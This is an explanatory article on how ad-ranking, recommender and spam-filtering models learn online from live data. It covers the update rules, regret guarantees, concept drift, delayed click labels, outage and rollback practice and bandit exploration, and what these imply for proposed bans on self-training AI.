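# Online learning in ad ranking, recommender and spam-filtering systems, and what it implies for bans on self-modifying AI

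## What is online learning?

Online learning is a way of training a machine-learning model while it is in use. After each new case or small group of cases (a click on an advertisement, a video that someone skips, an email that someone reports as junk), a program adjusts the model a little, and the adjusted model handles the next cases. "Online" means that the model learns as data arrive, not that it uses the internet. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the online learner that Google used to predict clicks on search advertisements. *WeiPS* (2020), a paper on software for large-scale online learning, reports that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Weibo all use the method to follow their users' interests.

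### Weights, training and serving

A machine-learning model computes an output from a list of features, which are facts about the case in numerical form, such as which words a search query contains, which advertiser is bidding and what hour it is. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts, and Google's click model had billions of them. Engineers write a procedure, called the optimiser, that sets the weights by comparing the model's outputs with known outcomes and computing how to change each weight to reduce the error. Running this procedure is called training, and using the resulting model on live cases is called serving, or inference.

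Most machine learning keeps training separate from serving. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's usual pattern, in which a model is trained offline for hours or days and then makes predictions in real time, up to tens of trillions a day for some products. Under this pattern, the model in service is frozen, meaning its weights don't change until people release a new version. Batch retraining means training a new version on stored data at intervals and swapping it in. In online learning, training continues alongside serving. The paper mentions this as an exception, found mostly among recommendation systems.

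### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a toy click model has two features that apply to a particular case, with weights of −1.2 and −0.8. The model uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as Google's system did.

1. Predict. The model adds the two weights to get −2.0, and a fixed S-shaped function converts that sum into a click probability of 11.9%.
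2. Act. An auction combines the estimate with the advertisers' bids and places the advertisement on the page.
3. Log the outcome. The system records the features and whether the user clicked (1) or not (0).
4. Compute the error. Suppose the user clicked. Prediction minus outcome is 0.119 − 1 = −0.881, and for each of these features that number is also the gradient, the rate at which the error grows as the weight rises.
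5. Change the weights. The optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result, so each weight rises by 0.088.
6. Serve again. The next time the same two features come up, the model predicts 13.9%. Had the user ignored the advertisement, each weight would have fallen by 0.012 and the next prediction would have been 11.7%.

In symbols, with $w_t$ for the weights at round $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the step size, the update is

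$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

This is online gradient descent, and apart from a rule that keeps the weights within chosen bounds there is nothing more to it.

Production systems need a lot of supporting infrastructure around that line. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the recommendation system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built for online training. A shopper may buy an item days after seeing it, so a program stores the features on disk and pairs them with the purchase when it comes in. The system also keeps two copies of the model. Training servers update one copy, and serving servers use the other to answer users, receiving new weights on a schedule. So even in an online learner, the weights used to answer users stay fixed for short periods.

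In this cycle, the optimiser, a separate piece of human-written code, changes the model's weights. The model does not decide to alter itself, and its predictions are not instructions to the optimiser. They do affect training indirectly, because the log contains clicks only on items that the model helped to place, so today's weights shape the data that produce tomorrow's weights. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and batch retraining has it too. Liu and colleagues trace the same path for both methods, from user to serving to training and back to the user. Online learning completes this path sooner than batch retraining, which takes a long time.

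### From frozen to continuous

There is no obvious engineering line between a batch-retrained model that people update and an online learner that updates itself. *Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Paradigm for Pruning Online Recommendation System with Non-Stationary Data* (2020) writes the interval between updates as Δ. The model finished at time *k*Δ serves unchanged until (*k*+1)Δ, when a version trained on the data from the meantime replaces it. This is conventional retraining when Δ is a month and textbook online learning when Δ is the gap between two examples. Real systems use intervals throughout this range.

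| Interval | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Several months | Training of Lumos, Facebook's image-understanding system | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| A week | Training of Facebook's translation and speech recognition | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| A day | Offline training of Facebook's News Feed ranking | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| A day | Release of Monolith's shared neural-network weights | Liu and colleagues |
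| An hour | Training of Facebook's search models | Hazelwood and colleagues |
| About a minute | Release of Monolith's weights for individual users and items | Liu and colleagues |
| Every example | Google's click-prediction algorithm, in training | McMahan and colleagues |

Monolith appears twice in the table because different parts of one model are updated at different rates. The weights for a particular user or video change quickly and take few resources to send, while the shared weights change slowly, so ByteDance's engineers send those once a day when traffic is low. News Feed also belongs at more than one point on the scale, because Facebook continued training the model online after the offline run in the table.

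Surveys of practice show the same spread. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) covers 3,000 training pipelines at Google over four months. Their models were updated seven times a day on average, and 1.12% of the pipelines produced more than 100 updates a day, or about one every 15 minutes. In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), practitioners reported intervals from an hour to a few months. One practitioner started each training run, which took three or four hours, as soon as the last one ended. That schedule could be called either frequent batch retraining or slow online learning.

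There is no mathematical boundary between online and offline learning either. McMahan and colleagues note in a footnote that online gradient descent is essentially the same as stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method for training models offline. In Monolith, online and batch training use the same queue of examples. The online trainer reads from the queue directly, while the batch trainer waits until enough examples have accumulated in storage.

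The word "online" refers only to how often a model's weights change. Whether a person approves each change is a separate matter and does not depend on the interval between updates. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Every night an automated process retrains it on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and then switches the production system to the new version. This is batch retraining by any definition, yet the release is automatic. At Google, by contrast, retraining was far more frequent, but only one retraining in four led to a deployment.

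### What changes and what stays put

A system can behave differently from one day to the next without any change to its weights, though to a user this looks the same as learning. Facebook's advertising models, for example, take a user's previous interactions as an input. Someone who clicks on a tent may see ads for camping gear an hour later because the stored data about that person changed, even if the model is frozen.

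The set of features can also change, and in some online learners this happens automatically. Google's researchers tested a rule that adds a new feature to the click model once it has appeared a certain number of times. Monolith gives a new user or video its own weights after enough appearances and deletes them after a period of inactivity. Growing or shrinking a model in this way is a somewhat larger change than adjusting existing weights. No engineer makes each change, but engineers wrote the rule and set its thresholds.

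Online learning changes a model's weights but not its code or its objective. The nightly job in *Look Before You Launch* puts new weights into production without a code change, and the same optimiser program computes them each night. The objective, or loss, is the formula that scores each error. Google's click model uses logarithmic loss, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened. People choose that formula and the update rule cannot change it, so the model still predicts clicks however many updates it receives.

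### Regret, and what the theory guarantees

Total error is a poor yardstick for a learner that must answer before the truth is in. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, points out that an opponent who waits for each answer and then declares the opposite correct can make the total loss of any learner arbitrarily large. Theorists therefore measure regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single set of weights, held fixed throughout and chosen with hindsight. If a spam filter makes 60 mistakes on a thousand emails and the best fixed filter would have made 45, the regret is 15. In general, over $T$ rounds with loss $f_t$ at round $t$,

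$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) \;-\; \min_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w).$$

The central result comes from Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. As Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004) restate it in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, gradient descent keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when the losses are convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so the descent can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. The result holds even if the data follow no stable pattern or an adversary chooses them.

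The square root comes from a trade-off in the step size. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two permitted settings of the weights and $G$ the largest possible gradient. For a constant step $\eta$, the standard proof gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2\, T}{2}.$$

A small step size $\eta$ makes $D^2/2\eta$ large, because the learner moves slowly away from a bad starting point. A large step size makes $\eta G^2T/2$ large, because each example changes the learner too much. The sum of the two terms is smallest at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, where it equals $DG\sqrt{T}$, which is the form of the bound in *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010). Dividing by $T$ gives an average excess per round of at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$, which is $DG/100$ after ten thousand rounds and $DG/1000$ after a million.

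In the long run, a simple learner that adjusts itself after every example will do about as well, on average, as the best fixed model chosen after seeing all the examples. This is a strong guarantee for such a crude rule, but it is easy to overstate.

If even the best fixed model is bad, a learner with low regret will be about as bad. The guarantee of low regret also requires convexity. Google's single-layer click model is convex, but deep neural networks like Monolith's are not, so for many current systems the guarantee is at most a guide. Regret also compares different weights only on the cases that actually occurred. In a feedback loop, where the learner's earlier choices shaped those cases, regret does not measure how things would have gone if other weights had been used from the start.

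For public policy, the most important limit of a regret bound is that it holds for whatever loss the engineers chose, sensible or not. A model with almost no regret on clicks is very good at predicting clicks, but the bound doesn't establish whether clicks track anything that users or society value.

### Concept drift

Companies accept the trouble of frequent updates because the relation a model has learned can change over time. This change, called concept drift, makes old weights less accurate. *OML-AD* (2024), a paper on detecting anomalies with online models, separates real drift, where the same input comes to mean something different, from virtual drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Real drift can be sudden or gradual.

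Advertising data drifts quickly. Hazelwood and colleagues report that a Facebook advertising model one day old was measurably worse than one an hour old. Interest in news also shifts. A reader who opens every story about an election until polling day may skip the subject a week later, but a model fitted to the campaign period will keep recommending election stories. Liu and colleagues argue that a user's interests can change within a minute, whereas patterns in images and language barely change over centuries. Spam drifts because spammers change it to evade filters. Hazelwood and colleagues treat the detection of offensive content as a specialised form of spam detection, with adversaries who constantly look for new ways past the filters, and Facebook retrained its models frequently to keep up.

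The benefit of updating a model's weights frequently varies a lot. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation on seven days of public advertising data, training models on the first five days and updating them through the last two. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The average AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones, so five-hourly updates gave most of the gain. They found a far larger benefit in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where AUC improved by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. They do not report how out of date the batch-trained model used for comparison was, so that figure is hard to interpret.

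A model can cope with drift without updating constantly. *TensAIR* (2022), which presents a system for training neural networks on live data, distinguishes between passive and active strategies. A passive strategy updates the model indefinitely, whether or not anything has changed, while an active one updates it only after detecting drift. The active strategy changes the weights less often, but it can let a program decide when to change them.

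### Why the definition is in dispute

In September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on "AI that can train itself", which he described as something "we don't have the capability to do right now", the news agency IANS reported. He meant systems that no longer depend on people for their training. But read literally, the phrase arguably fits a recommender that trains on the traffic it serves and deploys new weights every minute.

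## How does an ad-click model learn from live clicks, and what goes wrong?

As McMahan and colleagues explained in a talk on Google's system, a search engine earns money from an ad only when someone clicks it. It therefore can't rank ads by bid alone. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and 3% of searchers would click the ad, while another bids $1 and 5% would click. Showing the first ad earns 6 cents on average, and showing the second earns 5. The auction compares all candidate ads this way, using a predicted click probability for each, to determine which ads appear, in what order and at what price.

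In a simple form of the auction, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. The first ad needs to be worth 5 cents a showing to beat the second, so at a 3% click rate its owner pays about $1.67 per click. If the model underestimated the click rate at 2.6%, the ad could still win and nobody looking at the page would notice the error, but the advertiser would pay $1.92 per click, about 26 cents too much.

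The predictions therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that when the model predicts 5%, about 5% of those showings lead to a click. Ranking the ads correctly by click probability isn't enough. A faulty model that output the square of each true probability would give 0.09% and 0.25% for the two ads above. The ads would stay in the same order of click probability, so the model's AUC wouldn't change, but the second ad would now have the higher product of bid and probability and would wrongly win.

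### One click and one non-click

In symbols, Google's logistic regression computes a score $s$ and a click probability $p$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. If $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the gradient for each weight is $(p-y)\,x_i$.

If an ad has a score of −3, with two features present and a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, the model predicts a 4.74% chance of a click. A click gives an error of −0.953 and raises each weight by 0.095, so the next prediction is 5.7%. A non-click gives an error of 0.0474 and lowers each weight by 0.0047, so the next prediction is 4.70%.

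A click thus moves the score about twenty times as far as a non-click. At a click rate of 4.74%, there are also about twenty non-clicks for every click, so the upward and downward steps cancel out over time and the prediction stays where it is. If people start clicking more often than predicted, the upward steps outweigh the downward ones until the prediction catches up. This pulls the model towards calibration with the click rate in its log, which may differ from the actual click rate.

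### Google's update rule

Google's optimiser uses a more elaborate rule than this one, largely because of the model's size. Google copies the model to many data centres, where every non-zero weight takes up memory. In some of its models, half of all distinct features occur only once in billions of training examples. The engineers wanted the weights of such features to be exactly zero, which gradient descent almost never produces. Their solution was an algorithm that McMahan, in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader and Mirror Descent*, had introduced as a hybrid of two earlier methods. FTRL-Proximal, as he named it, picks the next weights by solving

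$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \left( g_{1:t}\cdot w \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s\,\lVert w-w_s\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1 \right).$$

The first term contains $g_{1:t}$, the sum of all gradients so far, and favours weights that would have reduced past errors. The second penalises distance from the weights used in earlier rounds, which prevents abrupt changes. Its coefficients $\sigma_s$ add up to $1/\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, so a smaller rate keeps the new weights closer to the old ones. The last term adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every unit of weight. Without that penalty, the rule produces exactly the same weights as gradient descent.

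Solving this formula seems to require every past gradient and every past set of weights. In fact the program needs only one running number per weight, $z_i$, to which it adds $g_i - \sigma_t w_i$ after each example, where $w_i$ is the weight just used. The new weight is then

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |z_i| \le \lambda_1,\\[2pt] -\eta_t\,\bigl(z_i - \mathrm{sgn}(z_i)\,\lambda_1\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

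where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Say $\lambda_1$ is 1 and a new word appears in a query where the model predicted 4.7% and the user clicked. The running number goes to −0.953, which isn't far enough from zero, and the word keeps a weight of zero. A second such click takes it to about −1.91, and the word gets a weight of about 0.09. So a single coincidence leaves no trace in the served model, though the training program remembers it.

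McMahan and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that ignores a feature until it has appeared a set number of times. For equal accuracy, the simpler rule needed 216% more non-zero weights. They could also store each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 with no measurable loss. Weights then move in steps of 1/8192, and ordinary rounding would discard many small updates. The program instead rounds up or down at random, so that the errors average out to zero.

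The learning rate itself is different for every weight:

$$\eta_{t,i} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta + \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}}.$$

Engineers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by testing. The sum in the denominator grows each time the feature appears, so new examples change the weights of common features less than those of rare ones. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 1, a feature with no history has a learning rate of 0.1. After 10,000 showings at a 5% click rate, the squared gradients add up to roughly 475 and the learning rate falls to about 0.0044. Using a separate rate for each feature instead of a single rate for the whole model cut the shortfall in AUC (one minus AUC) by 11.2%, and the team considered a cut of 1% large.

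### Training on a sample, testing on everything

Since clicks are rare, each one carries more information than a non-click. Google's training data include every query on which someone clicked an ad, but only a fraction $r$ of the rest. Without a correction, the predicted click rates would be far too high. If 50 of 1,000 queries led to a click and the program keeps a tenth of the others, the sample has 50 clicked queries and 95 unclicked ones, a click rate of 34% instead of 5%. To correct for this, the program multiplies the gradient of each unclicked query by $1/r$, here ten, so that the 95 count as 950. The correction is exact on average because the engineers chose the sampling rate.

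The model is tested on the same stream of examples it trains on. Before the model trains on an example, the system records its prediction and scores it against the outcome, a method McMahan and colleagues call progressive validation. No example is set aside for testing, and each prediction comes from weights that have not yet been trained on that example, as in live service. Google adds up the scores hourly and breaks them down by country, topic and page layout, because a small average gain can hide a loss in one country.

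Raw scores can mislead because some cases are easier to predict than others. A model that always predicts the average click rate has a logarithmic loss of about 0.199 per showing where that rate is 5% and 0.098 where it is 2%, though it has learned nothing about individual ads in either case. Google therefore compares models only on identical data. Facebook's engineers used normalised entropy, which divides a model's average loss by the loss from always predicting the average rate, according to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2021), a summary of their paper. A model that always predicts the average rate scores 1 in both cases, and anything lower is an improvement.

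Google also adds a calibration layer that corrects the model's predictions. It compares predicted with observed click rates on slices of the data and fits a curve that maps the first to the second. One version replaces the predicted click rate $p$ with $\gamma p^{\kappa}$, where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are fitted to the data. McMahan and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee how these corrections affect the live system without strong extra assumptions, because corrected predictions change which ads appear, and this changes the click rates that the correction is supposed to match.

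### Microsoft's Bayesian alternative

Microsoft approached the problem differently. Graepel, Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction*, presented the click model for its search engine Bing, known as adPredictor. Where Google's model holds a single number for each weight, a Bayesian model holds a bell curve: a mean $\mu_i$, which is the best current estimate, and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is large when the evidence is thin. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the one in Google's rule.)

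With $m$ for the sum of the means of the features present, and $\Sigma^2$ for the sum of their variances plus a constant $\beta^2$ for noise, the predicted click probability is $\Phi(m/\Sigma)$. The function $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and it has much the same S-shape as the logistic function. After each showing the mean of every feature present changes to

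$$\mu_i + y\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Sigma}\; v\!\left(\frac{y\,m}{\Sigma}\right), \qquad v(t)=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

with $y$ at +1 for a click and −1 for none, and $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve. The factor $v$ is large when the outcome was a surprise. The variances shrink at the same time, because the model now has more evidence.

Suppose an ad has a familiar feature with a variance of 0.01 and a brand-new one with a variance of 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the prediction is again 4.7%. A click moves the new feature's mean a hundred times as far as the familiar one's and raises the next prediction for the pair to 24%. A non-click would instead lower it to 3.9%. The starting variance matters a great deal, because when it is this large, a single click on an unknown ad changes the prediction sharply.

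Google's separate learning rates do a similar job with less computation. McMahan and colleagues show that one example can't change the score by more than the sum of the learning rates of the features present, when feature values are at most 1 and the extra penalties are off. In the earlier example this limit is 0.2. They use the limit to measure the model's uncertainty, and in their tests it did about as well as training 32 models on random parts of the data and measuring how much their predictions differed. It also means that one misleading click can barely change a well-established weight. Serious damage takes many bad examples, but a broken data pipeline can supply them in minutes.

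Two of adPredictor's designers, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Ralf Herbrich, later worked on Facebook's click model. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%. Facebook then had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers.

### Waiting for clicks

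All these methods require a record of whether the user clicked on each impression (an individual showing of an ad). A click produces a log entry, but most impressions get no click, and nothing is logged when a user ignores an ad. A program therefore matches clicks to impressions, typically with an identifier that appears in both logs. It holds each impression for a set time and labels it a non-click if no matching click has arrived by then.

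The length of this window is a compromise between fresh training data and accurate labels. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), notes for a Stanford course, cites a study by Twitter's advertising team which found that most clicks come within five minutes of the ad's appearance, but some come hours later. A short window keeps the data fresh but misses the late clicks. If 50 of 1,000 impressions eventually lead to a click and five of those clicks come too late, the model learns a click rate of 4.5% instead of 5%. A longer window catches more of these clicks, but the model is then more out of date.

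To avoid the wait, the program can label every impression a non-click immediately and add a second, positive example if a click arrives. With a true click rate of $p$, a thousand impressions then produce a thousand negative examples and $1000p$ positive ones, so the share of positives is $b = p/(1+p)$. The system can correct its predictions by solving for $p$, which gives $p = b/(1-b)$. At a true rate of 5%, the uncorrected model would learn 4.76%. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* describes tests of several methods for models that train continuously on incomplete labels. The company reports statistically significant gains in accuracy and revenue over the standard loss.

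Twitter's reasons for continuous training were seasonal changes and changes in advertisers' campaigns. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google's reliability engineers, reports that online training made critical pipelines more accurate than batch training alone did. It recommends starting with one large batch run over the stored data and then training online, which keeps the computation for each update proportional to the amount of new data. The guide also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model abruptly loses what it learned earlier when new data come in, and attributes this to the lack of supervision in online training.

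Some products need fresher models than others. In *An SRE's guide to optimizing ML systems with MLOps pipelines*, Saltonstall and Virji (2025) advise Google's cloud customers to set a formal target for the age of their data. They suggest seconds or minutes for weather forecasts and days or longer for spell-checkers, but give no figure for advertising.

### When the click log stalls

The labelling rule is dangerous when the servers reporting clicks fail but those reporting impressions keep working. Users go on clicking, but no clicks reach the matching program, so it labels every impression a non-click when the window ends. The optimiser then receives the same data as it would if every user had suddenly stopped clicking on ads.

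In the two-feature example, with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, about 110 of these false non-clicks would halve the prediction from 4.7% to 2.4%, and about 400 would bring it down to 1%. A large search engine could log that many showings of a popular ad very quickly. The auction would then undervalue the ads it ranks. Because weights with high learning rates fall fastest, predictions would fall by different proportions and the ranking would change, with new ads losing out to established ones. If the auction also required a minimum expected value, some ads would no longer be shown.

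Progressive validation would not reveal the problem, because it scores the model against the same false labels. A well-calibrated model at a 4.7% click rate has an average loss of about 0.19, most of it from the clicks. With the clicks missing from the labels, the loss drops at once to 0.05 and keeps falling as the predictions approach zero, so an engineer watching only the loss would think the model was improving rapidly.

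Monitoring therefore has to cover the incoming data as well as the model's accuracy. A program can compare the share of clicks in the last few minutes with the usual share for that time of day, and disconnect the trainer from the data if the two differ too much. The last good weights stay in service, so the online learner temporarily becomes a frozen model. Several accounts from Google recommend checks of this kind. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, advises anomaly detection on training data. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, lists the events that should count as a breach of a model's service targets, starting with data that are incomplete, too large or too small, or distributed differently on some slice.

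A cut-off of this kind responds the same way to a broken log and a real change in behaviour. A big news event might also halve the click rate within minutes, and that is when an up-to-date model would be most useful. False alarms do fairly little harm, though, because an hour's disconnection only makes the model an hour older. Genuine faults may also be common. The Stanford notes report that a large percentage of apparent shifts on monitoring dashboards are internal errors, such as bugs in the data pipeline or the wrong version of a model.

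A stalled log also harms a model retrained in batches, but the damage is smaller and comes later. If a model were retrained every night on the last 30 days of data, the stall would affect one hour out of 720. With even traffic, that would lower a learned click rate of 5% to about 4.993%, and engineers would have until the nightly run to find the fault and delete that hour's data. An online learner gives recent data more influence and starts using it before anyone has had time to check it.

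The same sensitivity helps the model recover once the clicks come back. A little over 300 correctly labelled showings would, on average, bring the example model's prediction from 1% back to 4% without human help, provided the ad still appears.

### Errors that hide their own evidence

When the model overrates an ad, the ad wins auctions, and the estimate falls each time a user ignores it. When the model underrates an ad, the ad loses auctions and often isn't shown, so it can't get the clicks that would correct the estimate. Two equally good ads with initial estimates of 5.1% and 4.9% could stay in that order indefinitely. The Stanford notes call this a degenerate feedback loop and give the example of songs, where people click the top song because it is at the top, and their clicks push it further ahead. McMahan and colleagues accept that a search engine must sometimes show ads about which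 it has little data, even at some cost.

A feedback loop that runs through more than one model is much harder to spot. Suppose one team's model chooses the ads and another's chooses how large to display them. A change in the second model alters the click rates from which the first one learns. The first then selects different ads, and the second learns from users' responses to them. Each team sees what looks like a change in user behaviour, though neither has touched its own model. Murphy and Underwood observe in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that companies very commonly run several models at once, and that the models' influence on one another can make it impossible to compare a new version with a stable baseline.

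### What the outage record contains

The most systematic evidence on such failures comes from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with large machine-learning pipelines and examines the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest continuous ones. The summary doesn't name the pipeline, but both authors had worked on Google's advertising systems. They classified each failure by whether machine learning caused it and whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed, meaning spread over many cooperating machines. Most outages did not centre on machine learning and had more to do with the system being distributed.

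The counts come from two secondhand accounts of the study, which don't quite agree. According to the Stanford notes, Papasian and Underwood reviewed 96 failures and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, leaving 36 (37.5%). McGlohon, who works at Google, reports that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". She may have used a stricter definition that left the other 30% in neither group. In both accounts, about a third of the failures were related to machine learning.

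This figure describes where failures began, not how they did their damage. The Stanford notes list a scheduler making a mistake and a program incorrectly joining data from several sources among the causes unrelated to machine learning. A stalled click log would probably belong in the same group, yet it harms users and advertisers by changing the model's weights. In a frozen model, the same fault would change nothing until the next retraining. So the study doesn't establish that online weight updates played a part in only a third of the outages. It also doesn't compare online with batch systems or account for the cost of each outage.

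Other practitioners report similar causes. An O'Reilly book chapter lists missing or mishandled data as a common reason training pipelines fail. In his 2021 talk, Underwood said that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, too few resources or serving errors rather than from the modelling. By 2013, Google's ad models already used thousands of input signals, and many developers worked on those signals independently. McMahan and colleagues describe a central index that recorded which models used each signal, with automatic alerts for changes and a list of approved signals. Much of the work of keeping an online learner safe seems to be this kind of record-keeping and monitoring.

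### How quickly can engineers undo the damage?

A system that saves regular snapshots of its weights can return to the last one from before a fault. O'Reilly's guide says a snapshot should also record how far training had got in the data, so that training resumes without skipping or repeating examples. If a log stalled, engineers would restore the earlier weights, delete or relabel the data from the stall, and let the trainer catch up.

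The guide has some evidence that this works. Many of Google's machine-learning outages began when teams deployed a new model that was of lower quality or in an incompatible format. After the first incidents, teams wrote and practised rollback procedures. In later ones, engineers limited the damage from a bad model "within the hour" and kept the service within its reliability target. But the guide also describes an outage in a global service where new models couldn't work with older serving software. The mismatch also slowed the rollback, which probably made the outage longer. Google now encourages teams to check compatibility automatically before both releases and rollbacks.

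Prevention relies on similar checks. Before a new version takes over, a program can test it on recent data it hasn't trained on and on a fixed set of queries with known good answers, then give it a small share of live traffic. The guide recommends automating as much of the process as possible, and treats waiting for a person to roll back a bad model as second best. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* did more of the work by hand, using on-call shifts, rollbacks and sometimes elaborate hand-written rules to block incorrect outputs.

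According to the guide, most of this advice is for models that retrain periodically. It applies imperfectly to a learner that changes every minute. Murphy and Underwood point out that a trial on a small share of traffic may have to run for a long time to be conclusive, because a model's behaviour depends on what users do, which varies with the time of day or year. An online learner's weights would have changed by the end of such a trial. Engineers can still use these trials to test the learning procedure, its features and its settings, but they have to rely on automatic limits and alarms for individual weight updates.

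Engineers detect faults less reliably than they reverse them. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) told fellow engineers that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore "detected first in public". Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production at all. The survey covered machine learning in general, but advertising companies have more reason than most to monitor their click models because they lose money whenever the predictions are wrong. Predictions can also get much worse without any visible breakdown if a feature means one thing in training and another in serving, as in O'Reilly's example of a postcode that the serving system reads as a cost.

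On this evidence, an error in an ad-click model is an operational fault that develops quickly and can be expensive. Engineers can usually find and reverse it if they have built the tools to do so, but this restores only the model's weights. The company can refund an advertiser who paid too much, while a small firm whose ads failed to appear for a day can't get that day's exposure back.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from the companies that run these systems, and most of it from Google. Google's reliability engineers have an interest in presenting these systems as manageable with good engineering, though they also made the least flattering observations above. Their accounts don't include the cost of any outage. Outage records also include only failures that somebody noticed, and in advertising people notice fastest when revenue falls. An error that made users click more would raise revenue,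 so the usual alarms might not flag it.

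## How do recommenders learn by trying things on their users?

A recommender chooses which articles, videos or products to show someone, and it gets data only on the things it chose. If a news site leads with a sports story and the reader ignores it, the log records that the reader didn't click, but not whether they would have opened a story on politics. Most machine learning doesn't have this gap. When a photograph is labelled "dog", a training program can score every possible answer, not just the one the model guessed.

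Statisticians call the recommender's situation a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. A contextual bandit is a method that uses facts about the situation, such as the reader's location and past clicks, to pick one option, and then learns from the outcome of that option alone. To learn about the others, it has to explore, which means showing options whose value is uncertain.

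### Why updating is not enough

Suppose a site has two articles, and readers click on A 10% of the time and on B 12% of the time. The model has shown each article 100 times and, by chance, A got 11 clicks and B got 9, so its estimated click rates are 11% and 9%. A frozen model that always shows the article with the higher estimate will show A forever, and the site will lose two clicks in every hundred views.

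Continual updating doesn't help here. Each new showing refines the estimate for A, which drifts down from 11% and settles at 10%. A still ranks first, because B's estimate stays at 9% as long as B is never shown. The model's predictions are now accurate for everything it shows, so an engineer checking its calibration would find no fault.

Now suppose the program picks at random between the two articles on one view in ten and shows the current favourite on the rest. This rule is called ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random picks. B gets half of those picks, or 5% of all views. With average luck, its estimate overtakes A's after about 57 showings, which takes about 1,100 page views, and B becomes the favourite. From then on the site's click rate is 11.9%, a tenth of a point lower than if it always showed B, because 5% of views still go to A. Those views give the program a chance to detect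 if A ever becomes the better article.

If A's true rate were 8%, updating alone would correct the mistake. After about 200 more showings, A's estimate would fall below 9%, the model would switch to B, and B's clicks would raise B's estimate to 12%. So a learner that never explores can recover from overrating an article only if the article's true rate is below the estimate for its rival, even when that estimate is wrong. The same problem can keep a good ad off a search page.

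Exploration and online learning are separate choices. A frozen model can show random articles, and engineers can save the results for the next retraining. An online learner that never explores will get stuck on A as a batch-trained one does, but sooner. Combining exploration and online learning is most useful where the options change quickly, as on a news site, because an article may be stale by the time a model is retrained each month on data about who likes it.

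### LinUCB on the Yahoo! front page

Picking at random is a crude way to explore. It spends as many views on an article that thousands of people have already ignored as on one that nobody has seen. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed a more selective method called LinUCB and tested it on data from the most prominent panel of Yahoo!'s front page. For each visitor, LinUCB gives every available article a score and shows the one with the highest:

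$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( x_{t,a}^{\top}\hat\theta_a \;+\; \alpha\sqrt{x_{t,a}^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_{t,a}} \right).$$

The list of features $x_{t,a}$ describes the visitor. The researchers grouped Yahoo!'s users into five clusters by taste, so in the simpler version of the method the list has six numbers, a constant and five scores for how closely the visitor fits each cluster. Article $a$ has a weight for each feature, and $\hat\theta_a$ is the list of these weights. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives a predicted click rate.

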